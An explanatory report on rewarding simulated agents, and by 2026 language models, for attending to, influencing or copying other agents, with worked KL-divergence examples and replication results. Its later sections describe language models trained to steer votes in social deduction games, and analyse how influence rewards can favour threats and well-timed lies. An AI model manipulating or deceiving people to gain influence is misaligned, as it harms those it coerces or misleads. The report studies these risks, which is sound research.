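# Built-in rewards for attending to, influencing and copying other agents

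## What does it mean to build a social reward into a learning agent?

A social reward is a number that a learning agent receives for looking at what another agent looks at, influencing what that agent does, or copying it. Computer scientists have written such rewards into simulated agents since at least 2011, mostly hoping that the agents will coordinate better or learn from one another. Some researchers also suspect that the human brain contains evolved, unlearned rewards of this kind. Researchers in both areas use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error.

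### Two agents and some apples

In the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe the problem as learning which action to take in each situation to maximize a numerical reward. Nobody tells the learner which action is right, so it has to find out by trying them.

In a simple example, two agents, A and B, move around a grid with apple trees. At each step an agent sees the squares around it and then moves, stands still or picks an apple. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it sees into an action, now usually a neural network that gives a probability for every possible action. Its *reward function* gives it a number at each step, here 1 for picking an apple and 0 for anything else. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to a lot of reward become more likely.

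The agent tries to increase its total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. So an agent can learn to walk past one apple to reach a tree full of them.

This reward function has no term for B, so in A's training B is just a moving patch of the grid. Suppose B is an expert that already knows where apples ripen and has no reason to teach. A would benefit from following B but may never discover this.

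### The social term and its weight

The direct remedy is to change A's reward function:

total reward = a × task reward + b × social reward

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) uses this form, with influence over other agents as the social part. The task reward is *extrinsic* and the social part is *intrinsic*. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an intrinsic reward as an additional signal that encourages some behaviour without direct feedback on the task.

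The weight b acts as an exchange rate between company and apples. Suppose a is 1 and A gets a social reward of 1 for every step it spends within two squares of B. If b is 0.01, a hundred steps of company are worth one apple, so A should leave B for any apple that takes fewer than a hundred steps away from B. Raising b to 0.5 makes an apple worth only two steps of company, so A will follow B and pass up apples that would take longer than that to get. Only the ratio of the two weights affects which policy is best.

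No theory gives the right ratio, so designers search for it. The best values of b that Jaques and colleagues found ranged from 0.146 to 4.825 across two games and three agent designs, partly because the designs measured influence in different ways. In one case the best a was zero for the part of the agent that chose which messages to send, but the part that moved around the grid still learned from the reward for apples.

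The weight can also vary. Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, start with b at zero and raise it over many episodes, because the attention of untrained agents is mostly noise and not worth matching. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, rescale the social term so that the designer controls its size relative to the rest of the reward.

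### An early example, made by hand

*Emerging Social Awareness* (Sequeira, Melo and colleagues, 2011) put two agents on a small grid with food. An agent gained 1 when it became full and lost 0.15 for every step it was hungry. Hunger began after 30 steps without a meal. The harshest version had only one source of food, and the agent that had just eaten restarted closer to it than the other did. A selfish agent could therefore eat repeatedly while the other went hungry.

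Sequeira and colleagues added two social signals. The first rewarded the agent that had eaten most recently for holding back at the food while the other agent tried to eat, and penalized it for eating. The second applied the same rule whether or not the other agent was there, as a sort of conscience. They then searched for the mix of weights that gave the highest combined fitness, measured as the two agents' total food reward over 100,000 steps.

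| Scenario | Best weights (food, social signal, "conscience") | Fitness with best weights | Fitness with food reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One food source | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2,355.8 | −4,029.9 |
| Food for both | 0.20, 0.80, 0.00 | 13,969.9 | 13,629.1 |
| One agent always wins a clash | 0.14, 0.57, 0.29 | 8,019.2 | 441.7 |

The tuned agents were unlikely to do worse in this comparison, since the search could have chosen "food only" as their mix. The size of the gap is more informative. It is large where one agent can starve the other, but only about 2.5 percent where there is enough food for both, even though the social signal has a weight of 0.80 there. A large weight changes little if the signal seldom fires or rewards what the agent would do anyway.

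The design's weakness is that its rule depends on food and on who ate last. It encodes one designer's idea of good manners in one game, and it can't be applied to a game without food. Jaques and colleagues criticize hand-crafted rewards in general for this reason, and the problem explains why later researchers looked for social rewards that a program can compute in any environment with more than one agent.

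### Intrinsic, extrinsic and innate

The word "intrinsic" causes some confusion when applied to animals' rewards. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an animal's nervous system computes its rewards. When an animal eats an apple, the reward signal arises in its brain. By that standard every reward is internal, including the reward from food. Barto adds that the learning process does not depend on where the signal came from, so the same algorithm works for both hunger and play.

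Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010) that there is no sharp computational distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Eating and exploring are both rewarded behaviours that affect reproductive success, but eating does so more directly.

For social rewards, the distinction between primary and secondary reward matters more. A primary reward is part of the reward function from the start, while a secondary reward is something the agent has come to value because it predicts a primary one. If B's company has reliably led A to apples, A will come to value B's company even though nobody put a social term in A's reward function.

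Singh and colleagues describe how psychologists settled whether curiosity is a built-in reward or a secondary one, learned through pairing with something like food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Exploring also stays rewarding without further pairings with food, whereas a secondary reward fades unless the pairing keeps recurring. Both tests could be applied to social behaviour, at least in principle.

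### Four ways to make one agent follow another

With **ordinary task reward**, agent A might happen to wander behind agent B and come upon ripe apples, and training then strengthens whatever A was doing. This is emergent social learning, and it needs a lucky start. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) shows why. In a common family of algorithms, the adjustment to the policy after each action is multiplied by the total reward that followed it. Suppose the apples lie behind a gate, and A watches B open it but never gets through itself. A's reward for that episode is zero, so its policy doesn't change, even though it has seen a perfect demonstration.

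An **auxiliary loss** is an additional measure of error that training tries to reduce. Ndousse and colleagues also train the learner's network to predict what it will see next, and they penalise the difference between prediction and observation. When B opens the gate, A's prediction is wrong, and reducing the error pushes the network to represent gates and B's habits. A gets no reward for following B, but if it does reach the apples, it has a much better representation of the world to learn with.

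Researchers used auxiliary losses before applying them for social purposes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) had an agent predict its upcoming rewards purely to shape the features in its network. They also trained separate policies to change the pixels on the screen as much as possible, but never used those policies to act. So a quantity can look just like a reward and still be auxiliary, as long as the policy that chooses the agent's actions isn't trained to maximize it.

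Jaques and colleagues gave agents a module that predicts other agents' actions. Some agents trained it only as an auxiliary task, while others also used it to compute an influence reward. Agents with only the auxiliary task outperformed agents with no such module, and agents that also received the influence reward did consistently better still.

**Curiosity.** *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) also starts from prediction error but uses it as a reward. Whereas an auxiliary loss trains the network to make the error small, this reward leads the agent to seek out places where the error is large. A may then follow B because B is the least predictable thing on the grid.

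Leaves in the wind are unpredictable too, so an agent rewarded for prediction error could watch them forever. Pathak and colleagues therefore measure error only on features that help to identify the agent's own last action. They list other agents, along with shadows, as possible distractions. With their fix, A should mostly lose its curiosity about a B that never affects it, so whether curiosity makes an agent sociable depends a good deal on how the designer defines surprise.

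With a built-in social reward, A gets b points for each step it spends near B. Given enough trial and error, A can discover that being near B earns points and start following it, even if following brings no apples or surprise.

On an ordinary day all four agents might look the same from outside. They come apart when circumstances change:

| Why A follows B | B stops finding apples | B becomes entirely predictable |
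|---|---|---|
| Task reward | A drifts away | A keeps following |
| Task reward with an auxiliary loss | A drifts away | A keeps following |
| Curiosity | A keeps following | A drifts away |
| Built-in social reward | A keeps following, if b is large enough | A keeps following |

The top two rows are identical because an auxiliary loss affects how easily A learns to follow without changing A's goal. Real systems also mix the routes, which makes them even harder to tell apart.

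### Who wants to know

Engineers have a practical interest in social rewards. The number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so a team that explores at random may never find a combination that works. Lee and colleagues give the example of two hunters who must step on a moving stag at the same moment. They are more likely to try this together if both are attending to the stag. Ndousse and colleagues consider machines that operate among people, such as a self-driving car on a road full of competent drivers who have no motive to teach it. An engineer need not care much which of the four routes produces the behaviour, provided it does so efficiently.

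Researchers on brain-like AI, meaning AI that would learn by the same broad principles as the brain, need to know whether a social behavior has its own innate reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Social drives 1* that the brain's reward function has dozens of innate terms, and that working out the social ones could help with alignment, the problem of getting an AI to have the aims its designers intend. A child might follow a parent because the genome supplies a reward for company, or because parents provide food and novelty. A designer has a reward term to copy in the first case, but may have nothing to add in the second.

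### Attending, influencing, copying

This report covers three kinds of built-in social reward. A joint-attention reward goes to agent A when it attends to the same things as agent B at the same time. An influence reward goes to A when its action changes what B does; *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has a variant that rewards A for changing what B believes. An imitation reward goes to A when it copies B's observed behavior.

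A reward for B's welfare differs from all of these because it needs B's payoff as an input, as in A's apples + 0.85 × everyone else's apples. Jaques and colleagues trained agents on that formula for comparison, and 0.85 was the best weight. The groups gathered more, but in one of the two games, every solution with a group score above 20 left at least one agent with a score of zero or less. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) also computes its intrinsic reward from the rewards that each agent has received or expects. Byrnes's "Sympathy Reward", which is pleasure at a friend's pleasure, is another reward for someone else's welfare.

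Agent A can earn reward for attending to, influencing or imitating agent B without any information about B's payoff, and its behaviour may not benefit B. For example, A could influence B by standing in its way. Some of these rewards do involve others' payoffs, though. Eccles and colleagues reward an agent for matching another's "niceness", a score for how much an agent's actions help or harm others.

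### Measuring a difference between probabilities

Influence and attention rewards both need a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, usually the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. Suppose B tends to follow A and comes to a fork. If you haven't seen where A went, you would put B's chance of going left at 50 percent. Once you have seen A go left, you would put it at 90 percent.

For each outcome, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average these using the new probabilities as weights:

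0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

One bit is the information in a single fair coin flip. If B always followed A, the answer would be 1 bit, and if B ignored A, it would be 0 bits.

The measure depends on which set you start from. Going from 90/10 to 50/50 gives 0.74 bits, while the reverse gives 0.53. When this asymmetry is a problem, researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set with the halfway mixture (here 70/30) and averages the two results. This gives about 0.15 bits in either direction. Lee and colleagues use it to compare attention maps, which works because each agent's attention is divided among the grid squares in shares that add up to one.

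*Mutual information* is the average KL divergence over all the moves A might make. It measures how much you learn about B's move by seeing A's. If A goes left half the time and right half the time, and B follows with 90 percent probability in either case, the average is again 0.53 bits. If A always went left, you would learn nothing about B's move by seeing A's, so the mutual information would be zero however reliably B followed.

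Mutual information is also the same in both directions, so it can't be used alone to tell which agent is influencing the other. If two agents head left because they both see the same tree, their actions will have high mutual information even though neither agent influences the other. Jaques and colleagues address this by holding the situation fixed and calculating how the probabilities of one agent's actions would have changed if the other agent had acted differently.

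## How does a reward for influencing others work, and what has it achieved?

To reward agent A for influencing agent B, a program needs an estimate of what B would have done if A had acted differently. The program can't observe this directly because A takes only one action at each step. Jaques and colleagues (2018) estimate this by running B's policy again with a different action from A as input.

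### Computing the reward

Suppose A acts first, and B sees A's action before choosing its own. The probabilities in B's policy then depend partly on what A has just done. The program computes A's reward in four steps:

1. It records B's probabilities given the action that A took.
2. It swaps in other actions that A could have taken, called *counterfactual* actions, and records B's probabilities for each.
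3. It averages these probabilities, giving more weight to the actions that A was more likely to take. The average is the best forecast of B's action for someone who hasn't seen what A did.
4. It measures the KL divergence of B's actual probabilities (step 1) from the average (step 3). That number is A's reward.

If there are more than two agents, the program adds up A's influence on each of the others. With *a* for A's action, *b* for B's action and *s* for the situation:

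influence reward = sum over the other agents of KL( p(b | a, s) ‖ p(b | s) )

Everything except A's action has to stay the same, including B's memory. B's network carries information over from earlier steps, and if that information also varied, A could get credit for a change caused by an earlier event.

Now some numbers. Say A moves with probability 0.25 and otherwise stays still. B goes up with probability 0.9 if A moved and 0.2 if A stayed. B's average probability of going up is then

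0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375

and its average probability of doing anything else is 0.625. With natural logarithms, which give the answer in *nats* (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), A earns:

- for moving, 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.375) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.625) ≈ 0.60
- for staying, 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.375) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.625) ≈ 0.07

A moves a quarter of the time, so its average reward is 0.25 × 0.605 + 0.75 × 0.072 ≈ 0.205 nats.

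This average is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is usually written as the average of log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ] over all pairs of actions. Since p(a, b) equals p(a) × p(b | a), the p(a) cancels and leaves log[ p(b | a) / p(b) ]. For a fixed action by A, averaging this over B's actions gives the KL divergence. Averaging the KL divergence over A's actions then gives the expected reward.

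A earns about eight times as much for moving as for staying, largely because it moves less often. A stays on 75 percent of steps, so B's average behaviour mostly reflects its response to staying, and that response can't be far from the average. If A were rewarded only for influence, it would start to move more often, and the gap between the two rewards would shrink. If A moved half the time and B responded as before, moving would earn 0.29 and staying 0.26, for an average of about 0.28. If A always moved, it would earn nothing. The reward therefore favours an agent that varies its behaviour in ways that B responds to.

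Jaques and colleagues could have used the mutual information itself as A's reward. They chose to reward each action separately so that A could tell which of its actions had the effect, which they expected to make learning easier.

An older intrinsic reward, *empowerment*, also uses mutual information. It rewards an agent for having control over the future, measured as the mutual information between its actions and the state of the world that follows. Jaques and colleagues describe their reward as a social form of empowerment, with B's action replacing the state of the world. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) keeps the state of the world as the target. Each agent tries to maximize control over its own future, and other agents matter because they interfere with that control.

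### Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two grid games with five agents each. An agent gains 1 point for every apple it collects. It can also fire a beam, but it loses 1 point for doing so, and any agent the beam hits loses 50.

In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so agents that pick too quickly can strip a patch for good. An agent gains in the short run by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others, but all the agents do better if they cooperate.

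The agents saw the games as images and learned with A3C, a standard algorithm from 2016. For comparison, Jaques and colleagues also quote published scores for *inequity aversion*, an earlier social reward that penalizes an agent when its rewards differ too much from the group's. These are the five agents' combined rewards at the end of training:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (A3C, apples only) | 89 | 485 |
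| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, using a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three kinds of influence agent beat the baseline in both games. Agents that influenced others through actions or messages did better than inequity-averse agents in Harvest and worse in Cleanup, while agents that used a learned model did the reverse. To beat inequity aversion in both games, a designer would have to know in advance which version to use in each. The main advantage of the influence reward is that it requires less information, since inequity-averse agents must be able to see each other's rewards.

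Agents rewarded for influence may also learn more slowly than agents with inequity aversion. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) compares the published learning curves for Cleanup, where inequity aversion reached about 250 within 160 million steps and influence through actions reached about 200 in 300 million.

### Influence through actions

In the first experiment, only some of the agents received the influence reward, and these influencers had to act first at each step. Otherwise two agents' actions could each depend on the other's. The best results came with one influencer out of five agents in Cleanup and three in Harvest. In Cleanup, the best setting also rewarded the agents that the influencer affected.

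Some of the improvement came from information about other agents rather than from the reward for influence. Jaques and colleagues trained another group of agents that could see what the others were doing, even when the others were out of view, but received no reward for influence. This group did better than the baseline but worse than the agents rewarded for influence.

The recordings show one way an agent gained influence. In Cleanup, most agents wandered while they waited for apples to grow, but the influencer learned to stand still unless it was going after an apple. When it moved, a nearby agent that couldn't see the apple could infer it was there, and changed its plans. When it stood still, an agent that had been cleaning the river could infer that no apples had appeared yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees, and they saw a similar effect in Harvest.

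The influencer's habit is consistent with the formula above, which weights A's possible actions by how likely they are given what B can see. B can't see the apple, so A's sudden move is unlikely given B's view, even if A sets off every time it sees an apple. The influencer wasn't rewarded for being informative, but the other agents would have no reason to respond to it if it moved at random.

Jaques and colleagues also built a small environment to check that the reward worked as intended. One agent starts inside a closed box, and another can open the box or eat apples. Agents rewarded only for eating apples never opened the box once their behaviour had settled. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88 percent of episodes, usually within the first few steps, and the influence reward spiked when they did. Because the apples never run out, an agent gave up very little by freeing the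 other. The test shows that the reward can produce a helpful act when helping is the most influential thing to do, but it doesn't show whether influence is benign in general.

### Influence through messages

In the second experiment, each agent sent the others a one-symbol message at every step, which they received at the next step. The best Cleanup agents chose from nine symbols and the best Harvest agents from seven. Self-interested agents generally fail to use a channel like this, because at first nothing ties a symbol to anything in the game.

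Each agent's network had two outputs. One chose movements and learned only from the reward for apples. The other chose symbols and learned from how much those symbols influenced other agents' next actions. The comparison agents had the same two outputs, but both outputs learned from the reward for apples.

Influence agents were more consistent than the comparison group in which symbol they sent with each of their own actions. Their symbols also helped considerably in predicting what another agent would do next, but only at moments of high influence. In the comparison group, symbols were almost no help. An agent's influence was above its own average in less than 10 percent of steps, so listeners seem to have ignored most messages and acted on a few.

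To see whether those few messages were useful to the listener, Jaques and colleagues compared how much agents were influenced with how much reward they earned from the game, across 100 combinations of settings and random starting points. The correlation was .67 in Cleanup and .34 in Harvest, which is what you'd expect if listeners responded mainly to messages that helped them find apples. But the differences in settings weaken this evidence, because a setting that made agents learn better in general could have raised both their responsiveness and their apple count.

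### Influence with a learned model of others

In both of these experiments, the program needed access to B's network to find out what B would have done. An animal can't get that access to another animal, and neither can a robot that meets a stranger's robot. The third experiment doesn't require it.

Each agent gets an extra module that predicts the others' next actions from their previous actions and its own view of the game. It learns from the actions they then take. To compute its influence on agent B, agent A feeds its alternative actions into its own module and compares the predictions. The calculation now relates A's action at one step to B's action at the next, which avoids circular influence and lets all five agents be influencers at once.

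If A's predictions are poor, its influence reward is mostly noise. Jaques and colleagues therefore rewarded A only for influencing agents it could see, since it predicted those more accurately. They note that this might encourage agents to stay close together, which they consider reasonable because people also like to spend time near others. The third reward is therefore partly a reward for being near other agents, and we can't tell from the scores how much of the benefit came from that.

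This version had the best score in Cleanup, 392. In Harvest it scored 588, above the baseline's 485 but far below the 1,073 of the agents whose influence was calculated directly from B's network.

### How reliable are the scores?

The scores come from the best settings Jaques and colleagues found, each run from five random starting points. They searched equally hard over the settings all the agents shared, but the influence agents had more settings to adjust, including the weight of the reward, the number of influencers and the length of a *curriculum* that phased the reward in over 20 million to 350 million steps. These extra settings gave the influence agents more chances of a lucky result. However, the influence agents still scored higher when Jaques and colleagues averaged over the five best settings instead of using only the best one.

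Jaques and colleagues also excluded some of the Harvest runs. Sometimes one agent never learned to pick apples, which left more for the others and made it easier for the patch to recover. The group's score then rose even though one of its agents had failed to learn. Dropping those runs is defensible, and earlier researchers had done the same, but it means that the Harvest figures describe only the runs in which every agent learned to forage. As a check, the team multiplied each group's score by a measure of how equally the agents shared it, and the influence agents still did best.

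Scores in Cleanup depend heavily on tuning and vary between runs. On the code-sharing site GitHub, joonleesky (2019), in *train_baseline might not working in cleanup environment*, reported that all the agents in a baseline run had settled on a score of zero. Jaques replied that zero was the normal score for A3C agents in Cleanup, and that the paper's higher figure came from a "super extensive hyperparameter sweep". An agent at the river can't see the apples that its cleaning produces, and the others may have eaten them all by the time it walks over, so it learns to stop cleaning. The unusually strong baseline counts in the paper's favour. But if a baseline can score 0 or 89 depending on how long it is tuned, a difference of 100 points between two methods is hard to interpret. The same user later trained inequity-averse agents from five starting points, and scores rose sharply in only one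 run.

The calculation also takes a lot of computation. According to Lee and colleagues, the number of network passes it adds to each training step grows with the number of possible actions times the number of agents. With eight actions and five agents, that is on the order of 40 extra passes. Lee and colleagues offer their joint-attention reward as a way to get agents to coordinate with less computation.

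### Attempts to repeat the results

Other people's attempts have been less encouraging, although none of them was a full repeat of the original experiments.

Heemskerk's (2020) master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, combined curiosity with empowerment to try to speed up learning in Cleanup and Harvest. Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards made a significant difference. The thesis used PPO, a newer algorithm than A3C, without tuning its settings, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest. Because the original baseline needed so much tuning, the result is weak evidence of what the reward can do at its best, though it suggests that the benefit is hard to achieve.

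The public code for the two games includes agents that learn a model of other agents. But timf34's copy of the code, *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, has results only for untuned PPO. Its notes list A3C, the algorithm used to get the original scores, as untested.

Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) ran the closest thing to an independent test in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*. They rebuilt the learned-model version at Stanford using PPO, gave the influence reward to all five agents and tuned the settings for every method. In Cleanup, the influence agents did slightly better than agents trained on apples alone, but no better than agents with an ordinary curiosity reward, which is not defined in terms of other agents. Agents that could see each other's rewards and cared about them to different degrees did best by a large margin. In Harvest, most methods scored about the same.

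However, Xiang and colleagues trained for at most 1 million steps, while Jaques and colleagues' learning curves ran to roughly 300 million and their curriculum alone took at least 20 million. Xiang and colleagues' influence agents performed best after 726,000 steps in Cleanup and 966,000 in Harvest, so they may still have been improving. These results suggest that the influence reward has no special advantage early in training, and nobody appears to have independently confirmed the large advantage that Jaques and colleagues saw later on.

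### From actions to states

Since 2018, researchers have kept the idea of comparing what happened with what would have happened, but have changed what counts as influence.

In the original method, A influences B by changing B's choice of action. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) instead measures A's effect on B's next state, such as B's position. Agents can affect each other only in certain situations. A robot standing in another robot's path has a lot of influence over it, whatever the first robot does next, while a robot on the far side of the room has hardly any. The method therefore estimates how much B's next state depends on A's action, whichever action A picks, given where everyone is now. An agent's reward is the average influence that the others have over it, which draws the agents into places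 where they can affect one another.

In *PIMAEX* (2025), each agent rewards its peers for influencing it in ways that lead it to situations it hasn't met before. The method uses influence to encourage exploration in games where the task reward is rare or misleading.

### Looking further ahead

Both the original method and that of Du and colleagues measure influence only one step ahead, and neither tests whether the influence was useful. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, give an example from a game in which several predators chase prey. If predator A steps aside to let predator B through, little changes at first, but a few steps later B is better placed to catch the prey. If A cuts across B's path, B has to swerve immediately. With a reward for immediate influence, A is rewarded for cutting across B's path but not for stepping aside.

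Yu and colleagues deal with the delay by training a model that predicts how the whole game will develop. From a given moment, the model simulates what happens after A's real action and after several alternatives. All the agents follow their usual policies from then on, so the effect of A's action can spread through their responses. A's influence score is the average difference between its teammates' futures after the real action and their futures after the alternatives.

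They reduce the reward for harmful influence by multiplying the influence score by a number between 0 and 1, which they call a gate. The gate is higher when the team's prospects have just improved, as measured by the task reward received plus the change in the estimated value of the team's situation. If A's influence score is 0.8, a gate of 0.9 gives A a reward of 0.72 before weighting, while a gate of 0.1 gives only 0.08.

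Yu and colleagues report average gains of 26.9 percent over leading earlier methods in simple pursuit and navigation games, and 10.1 percent in small battles from the video game StarCraft II. The earlier methods tested in the pursuit and navigation games included Jaques and colleagues' reward. With the gate, the reward no longer depends only on what other agents do. It also needs a good estimate of how well the team is doing, which isn't available early in training, when the team has hardly ever scored.

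### Choosing what to influence

Agents can also spread their influence too thinly. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Lee and Han, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which two agents have to push one of two boxes to a wall. A box barely moves unless both agents push it together, and the agents get no reward until it reaches the wall. Agents that explore at random almost never push the same box for long enough.

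Park and colleagues pay the agents for their joint influence on each part of the game's state, such as the position of a box. They measure this by comparing how much that part changed with how much it would have changed if one of the agents had acted at random. Two further rules make the agents concentrate:

- **Persistence.** The program keeps a running total of recent influence on each part of the state and multiplies new influence by it. Suppose the agents have an influence of 1 on the same box for four steps in a row, and the total fades by 1 percent per step. They earn 1, 1, 1.99 and 2.97. If they then switch to the other box, they start again at 1.
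- **Neglected targets.** Parts of the state that have hardly varied so far get more weight. The agents' own positions change all the time, while the boxes stay where they are, so the boxes become the more valuable target.

Only the full method solved the task. Agents given just one of the two rules failed, as did agents given any of several rival rewards. One rival, an earlier method called LAIES, rewards influence on parts of the environment that a human designer picks. It failed even though it targeted the right parts of the state in this task. Park and colleagues therefore conclude that agents need to keep influencing a shared target as well as know what it is.

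### Influencing opponents

In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) train teams to influence their opponents, which follow fixed strategies in simulated battles. A team can't directly control where the enemy goes, but it can move its own units, and the enemy reacts one step later.

The method separates the parts of the state that the team changes directly, mainly its own units' positions, from the parts that the enemy controls. A learned model predicts the enemy's next response, and the program calculates how much a slight change in each part the team directly controls would shift this prediction. If moving one unit slightly to the left would make the enemy turn, that unit's position gets a high weight. Each agent earns a reward for changing the highly weighted parts by more than its policy normally would. As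 training goes on, the weights depend less on the enemy's response and more on how much each part matters for winning.

Kim and colleagues trained teams against some enemy strategies and tested them against others, over five battle scenarios with eight training runs each. Against familiar strategies the teams won 78.2 percent of battles, compared with 61.0 percent for MAPPO, a standard algorithm with no influence reward. Against unfamiliar strategies they won 59.5 percent, compared with 34.5 percent. The researchers also took the method apart, using a version in which they had sorted the state by hand:

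| Version | Wins against familiar strategies | Wins against unfamiliar strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.0% | 56.5% |
| Weights based only on the enemy's response | 67.6% | 40.2% |
| Weights based only on value for winning | 65.7% | 37.1% |
| No intrinsic reward | 59.4% | 28.1% |
| MAPPO | 53.7% | 19.7% |

Rewarding influence helps on its own here, and it helps more when combined with information about what wins. These results are limited to opponents that react but don't learn, and the measure of influence can miss an effect that takes several steps to appear if nothing visible changes in between.

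Some of these improvements may be overstated, because methods often do worse in other researchers' papers than in the papers that introduce them. Kim and colleagues tested LAIES, which won 53.9 percent of battles against familiar strategies and 21.5 percent against unfamiliar ones, both lower than plain MAPPO. Yu and colleagues tested PMIC, a 2022 method that strengthens the link between agents' joint actions and the state of the game when the team is doing well and weakens it when the team is doing badly. PMIC also did worse than MAPPO on at least three of their six StarCraft maps. These comparisons may be unfair to LAIES and PMIC, because researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. Any comparison that a newer method wins may be unfair for the same reason.

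### Language models that steer votes

By 2026 researchers were also using influence rewards to train language models. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used rewards to fine-tune models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters on games such as Avalon and Werewolf. In these games, some players have secret roles, and the group argues and votes.

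A reward for winning didn't work reliably. In Avalon, the model's average result rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, where 1 is a win and 0 a loss. In Werewolf, it climbed to 0.88, then fell to 0.38. How well a player argues doesn't always determine whether it wins, so the model learns little from the final result about which of its statements helped.

Zhang and colleagues then rewarded particular skills. Models rewarded for working out other players' hidden roles improved steadily, and one went from 55 to 78 percent accuracy at telling which side each Avalon player was on. Models rewarded for influencing other players' votes, or for getting a proposed team approved, also learned to do so, but their gains depended more on the exact definition of the reward and on how the researchers set up the interaction.

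In 2018, Jaques and colleagues rewarded an agent for influence, counting any change it caused in another agent's actions. To steer votes, Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded changes toward a particular outcome, such as a vote against a chosen player. This gives the model a clearer training signal, but somebody has to choose which outcome to reward in each game, and rewarding influence was originally attractive partly because it avoided that kind of hand-crafting.

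## Does a reward for influence make agents helpful or manipulative?

The influence reward measures how much agent A's action changes agent B's behaviour, regardless of whether the change is good for B. In the worked example above, A moved a quarter of the time and earned 0.60 nats each time, because B then usually went up. If A's move is a threat, and going up means abandoning a tree full of apples, the probabilities stay the same, so A still earns 0.60 nats for threatening B and 0.07 for leaving it alone.

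Agents in Cleanup and Harvest can threaten each other because they can fine each other with the beam. Once B has learned to flee when A turns towards it, A can gain influence just by turning. The best influence weight Jaques and colleagues found in Harvest for agents with a learned model of others was 2.521. At that weight, a threat that produces 0.60 nats of influence adds about 1.5 points to A's reward, which is more than the 1 point A loses by firing an occasional shot to keep the threat credible.

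Jaques and colleagues concede that an agent may be able to influence another non-cooperatively. They describe helpful signalling, but they looked for it in recordings of high-scoring agents. Those recordings would not include a group whose members kept fining each other 50 points, because such a group would not have scored highly.

In *Deception in Social Learning* (2021), Chelărescu reviews methods that let agents shape one another's behaviour, including the influence reward, and asks what would happen if one agent could influence the rest of the group while competing with them. Most experiments on agents that reward each other can't show this, because their agents are identical or nearly so.

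### The free-listener reply

Jaques and colleagues argue that the problem doesn't arise when A can gain influence only by sending messages. In their message experiment, the only reward B gets for its movements is the apples it collects. If A's symbols contain nothing useful, B can ignore them without losing anything, and A then loses its influence reward. To stay influential, A has to send symbols that help B find apples. Consistent with this, the most influenced agents also tended to collect the most apples.

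This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out occasional lies. B will learn to listen if listening brings it more reward on average than ignoring A. Suppose B gains one apple from an honest message, loses three from a lie, and can't tell the two apart. If A lies once in every ten messages, B gains nine apples and loses three, so it should keep listening. A can then save its lies for when they benefit A most.

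A would also need a motive to lie. In the best Cleanup setting, the part of A that chose messages got no reward for apples, so it had nothing to gain from misleading B. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about speakers with interests of their own.

Credible threats are a bigger problem for the argument. If A reliably sends a particular symbol just before firing its beam, the symbol gives B useful information, and B does better by fleeing than by ignoring it. B would do better still if A had no beam. So a message can help the listener, given the speaker's plans, even though the speaker makes the listener worse off overall. The message experiment limits this danger because the part of the agent that fires the beam learns only from the game's own rewards, so firing is reinforced only if it leads to more apples for the agent.

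### Where listeners aren't free

The reply depends on A and B meeting repeatedly. Jaques and colleagues note that lying might be worthwhile in a one-off interaction, where the speaker has no later influence to lose. A telephone scammer is in this position, and so is a trader in a market where participants come and go under new names. A public record of each trader's past conduct helps, since B can then learn from the experience of A's earlier victims.

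B must also be able to ignore A, and to learn when to do so. A pedestrian can't ignore a robot that is blocking a doorway. An employee who ignores a manager's advice takes some risk, because the manager also controls pay and promotion. A listener that has stopped learning, such as a language model with fixed weights, may fall for the same trick in every conversation.

The last condition is that A doesn't benefit from B's mistakes. This condition fails in bargaining, in much of advertising and in any game with a hidden traitor. Repetition helps less here, because a single well-timed lie may be worth more to A than all the influence A loses afterwards.

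### Control over another agent's future

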